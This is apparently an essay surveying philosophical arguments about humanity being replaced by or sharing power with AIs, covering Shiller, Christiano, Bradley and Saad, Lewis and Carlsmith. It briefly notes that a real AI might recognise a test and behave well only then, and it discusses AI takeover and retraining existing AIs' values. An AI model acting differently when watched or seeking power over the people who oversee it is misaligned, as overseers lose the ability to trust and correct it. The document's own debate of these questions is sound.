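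Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) goes much further. He argues that we should plan our own extinction and leave the planet to artificial beings who can live better lives. He starts from a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't make the lives of future generations much worse for a small gain to ourselves. For example, we shouldn't go on heating the climate, even though a different policy would mean that different people were born. He finds no good way to accept this principle without also accepting a second, that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when we would lose little by doing so, even if this changes who they are.

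He then assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that match ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we can fairly easily leave out human faults such as cruelty and ageing. Such beings might also need less land and energy. He concludes that if the same resources could support either humans or much happier artificial beings, it would be good and decent to choose the artificial ones.

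Shiller doesn't want to force anyone into this or ban anyone from having children, and he doesn't want anyone to kill themselves. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether we would have a duty to do it. If the world would be poorer without any humans, he thinks keeping a few small communities would be enough.

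The weak point in applying this to real AIs is the assumption that we could easily leave out the faults, which people who worry about AI deny. Shiller's successors are also thoroughly designed, which is what Hanson attacks as value totalitarianism, so Shiller does little to help Hanson defend AIs whose makers left their values to drift. Shiller accepts that some readers will reject an assumption because they can't accept the conclusion, and he thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious.

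Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, is also open to handing the world to AIs, but only to certain ones. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his remark that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks this feeling comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo that spread across the universe in pursuit of something like profit might have some moral value, but that isn't obvious.

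He calls an AI "unaligned" if it isn't trying to do what its operators want, so an unaligned AI could still want something good. He imagines a simulated Earth on which intelligent life evolves and builds a civilisation slightly behind our own. If we faced a serious risk of extinction, we might do better to let these beings take over. But we should first test them, for instance by seeing whether they would let a simulated civilisation of their own take over from them. This would test how they treat strangers with different values, and they could pass without sharing our tastes. A real AI would be much harder to judge this way, because it might recognise the test and behave well only for that reason.

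### Would anybody be there?

We can be much more confident that our great-grandchildren will have experiences than that AIs will, because our great-grandchildren will have brains like ours. A reader of *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* suggests this is the real disagreement between Hanson and his critics. Hanson pictures AIs as beings with unfamiliar values, while his critics picture something that optimises without valuing anything. The reader asks whether a world of automated factories turning out self-driving cars, with no humans left, would be a future with different values or simply a loss.

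Doubts about AI experience have a basis in evidence, though Hanson treats them as another sign of partiality. We believe other people are conscious largely because they resemble us, and AIs resemble us less. If there were a 60% chance AIs were conscious, replacing humanity with them, as Shiller proposes, would carry a 40% chance of leaving nobody on Earth to enjoy anything. Waiting until we knew more would do little harm by comparison.

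Doubts about whether AIs are conscious, however, apply to obedient AIs as much as to rebellious ones, because we can infer little from an AI's aims about whether it feels anything. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who think unaligned AIs are less likely to be conscious are probably picturing the stereotype of a machine that makes only paperclips. These doubts are therefore a reason to keep humans in existence, whichever kind of AI people build.

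People can also fear AIs and care about their welfare at the same time. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe the dangers of creating AIs that threaten humanity and of mistreating AIs that deserve moral consideration. They argue that if we create AIs that deserve such consideration, avoiding both dangers will be extremely difficult.

### Wanting one's own kind to continue

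A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive without thinking that it is better than other languages or that its speakers matter more than other people. Few people would call her prejudiced unless she tried to stop her neighbours from speaking English. In the same way, someone can want humans to still exist in a thousand years without despising AIs.

Hanson's comparison with hostility to immigrants overlooks that turning immigrants away can harm people who already exist, whereas not building an AI can't make that AI suffer. But once AIs with their own interests exist, people who want to deny them any share of the world will need a better reason than loyalty to humans.

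Shiller groups attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race, because he finds no weighty justification for it. But some attachments don't seem to need justification. A father is entitled to care more about his daughter than about the girl next door without showing that his daughter is more talented.

However, he would be wrong to conclude from his love that she was the better surgeon. Likewise, people may prefer a human future, but that preference gives them no reason to expect AIs to be violent. If they let it influence their forecasts, Hanson is right to call them biased.

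### Should the Greeks have controlled us?

Carlsmith argues that even if our descendants become as foreign to us as AIs, this could be a reason to worry more about future humans, not less about AI. His question of whether the ancient Greeks would approve of us on reflection also exposes a conflict in Hanson's position.

Hanson's argument that ordinary human change is as alarming as AI depends on the Greeks being horrified by how humans changed. But if they would be horrified, he can't show that leaving the future alone was wise from their own point of view, because that requires their approval. Even if they would approve, past change is no reason to accept AIs unless we would likewise approve of AI values.

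Hanson could answer that no generation should have the final say, so our approval of our own values counts as much as the Greeks' horror at them. But then an AI's approval of its own values would count too, whatever those values were. Hanson doesn't rely on a view this extreme, since he defends AIs partly by predicting that they will resemble us.

Carlsmith's reply covers only the fear of a future we would find worthless. People are also afraid that AIs will kill them, and hardly anyone fears that from their grandchildren. Someone who wanted to prevent a horrifying future also wouldn't have to preserve today's opinions in detail. They could leave room for any change they would approve of on reflection.

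### One generation's power over the rest

Controlling the future has its own dangers, which Carlsmith explores through C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis argued that when humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. Eventually one generation might learn to shape human nature as it liked. A few hundred people, whom he called the "conditioners", could then decide what billions of others would value.

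Parents and teachers have always tried to pass on their values, but Lewis thought they used to be bound by the same moral law as the children they taught. He compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly, whereas the conditioners would be like poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. For example, a Roman father who tells his son that it is noble to die for Rome is teaching him if the father believes it himself, but conditioning him if he says it only because obedient soldiers are useful.

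Carlsmith takes Lewis's worry seriously because AI could put some people alive today in the conditioners' position. Developers already choose many of the values they try to give their AIs, and those AIs may shape the world for a long time. But he rejects Lewis's claim that anyone who shapes others' values without believing in an objective moral law must be a tyrant. Suppose you can create one of two people and then give that person a machine that makes either joy or paperclips. You create Bob because you know he loves joy and will choose it. Carlsmith thinks Bob is as free as anyone else. Nobody threatens him, he can think for as long as he likes, and he chooses joy because he wants it.

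Shaping the future can still be tyrannical. A dictator who filled the world with happy, loyal copies of himself wouldn't have to brainwash anyone, but Carlsmith would still object. He worries more about changing minds that already exist, as AI training may do. He imagines a Nazi about to kill five children, and a dart that would make the Nazi permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks it would be permissible to fire the dart, much as it would be to shoot him, but wrong to fire it at a peaceful neighbour just because she loves paperclips. By this standard, developers would have a much stronger case for training violence out of an existing AI than for removing every taste they don't share.

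Declining to influence the future is not neutral either, because it leaves the values of later generations to chance, natural selection and whoever is still trying to influence them. Carlsmith wants our civilisation to become far wiser before it makes any choice it can't undo, and to make such choices fairly, with many people taking part.

### Sharing power with people who love paperclips

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith agrees with Hanson on much. (Clippy is a nickname for an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.) He says AI risk is largely, though not entirely, a more general and intense form of the existing problem of how to balance power between agents with different values.

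He imagines a human sect that appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind and law-abiding, but they spend most of their money on making paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their gardens. Most of us would leave them alone, as we do stamp collectors. He then supposes that they are also cleverer and harder-working than everyone else, and that within a few decades they will hold more power than all other groups combined, without having cheated anybody. They will go on respecting other people's rights, and everyone else will live well, but most of the galaxies that humanity can reach will become paperclips.

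Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. But he doesn't think it would wrong us the way an invasion would, because nobody owns those distant galaxies. People can justifiably use force against someone trying to kill them, but not against a rival who is fairly outcompeting them for empty land. Many discussions of AI say that AIs would have the "wrong values", which combines these two complaints.

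You can also use the sect to check for bias by imagining conscious humans with an AI's aims and abilities doing whatever you fear the AI will do. If they would kill everyone, they warrant just as much fear, and your fear of the AI has nothing to do with its being artificial. If you would tolerate the peaceful sect but not equally peaceful AIs, the difference comes from loyalty to humans, doubt about whether AIs feel anything, or doubt that they would stay peaceful.

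Carlsmith applies the same standard to a proposal by Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, programmers who could take over the world instead build an AI that does what all living humans would want if they were wiser and better informed. Carlsmith asks why only humans should have a say, if by then we share the world with AIs that matter morally. Excluding them just because they aren't human would be prejudice, and if we excluded them because their values differ from ours, the same reasoning would exclude many humans too and, taken far enough, everyone but the programmers.

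He would still exclude some values, whoever holds them, such as a wish to murder people or torture them in private. But he thinks there may be a period when humans and AIs have comparable power. During that time, promising peaceful AIs a fair share of the future would give them a reason to work with us.
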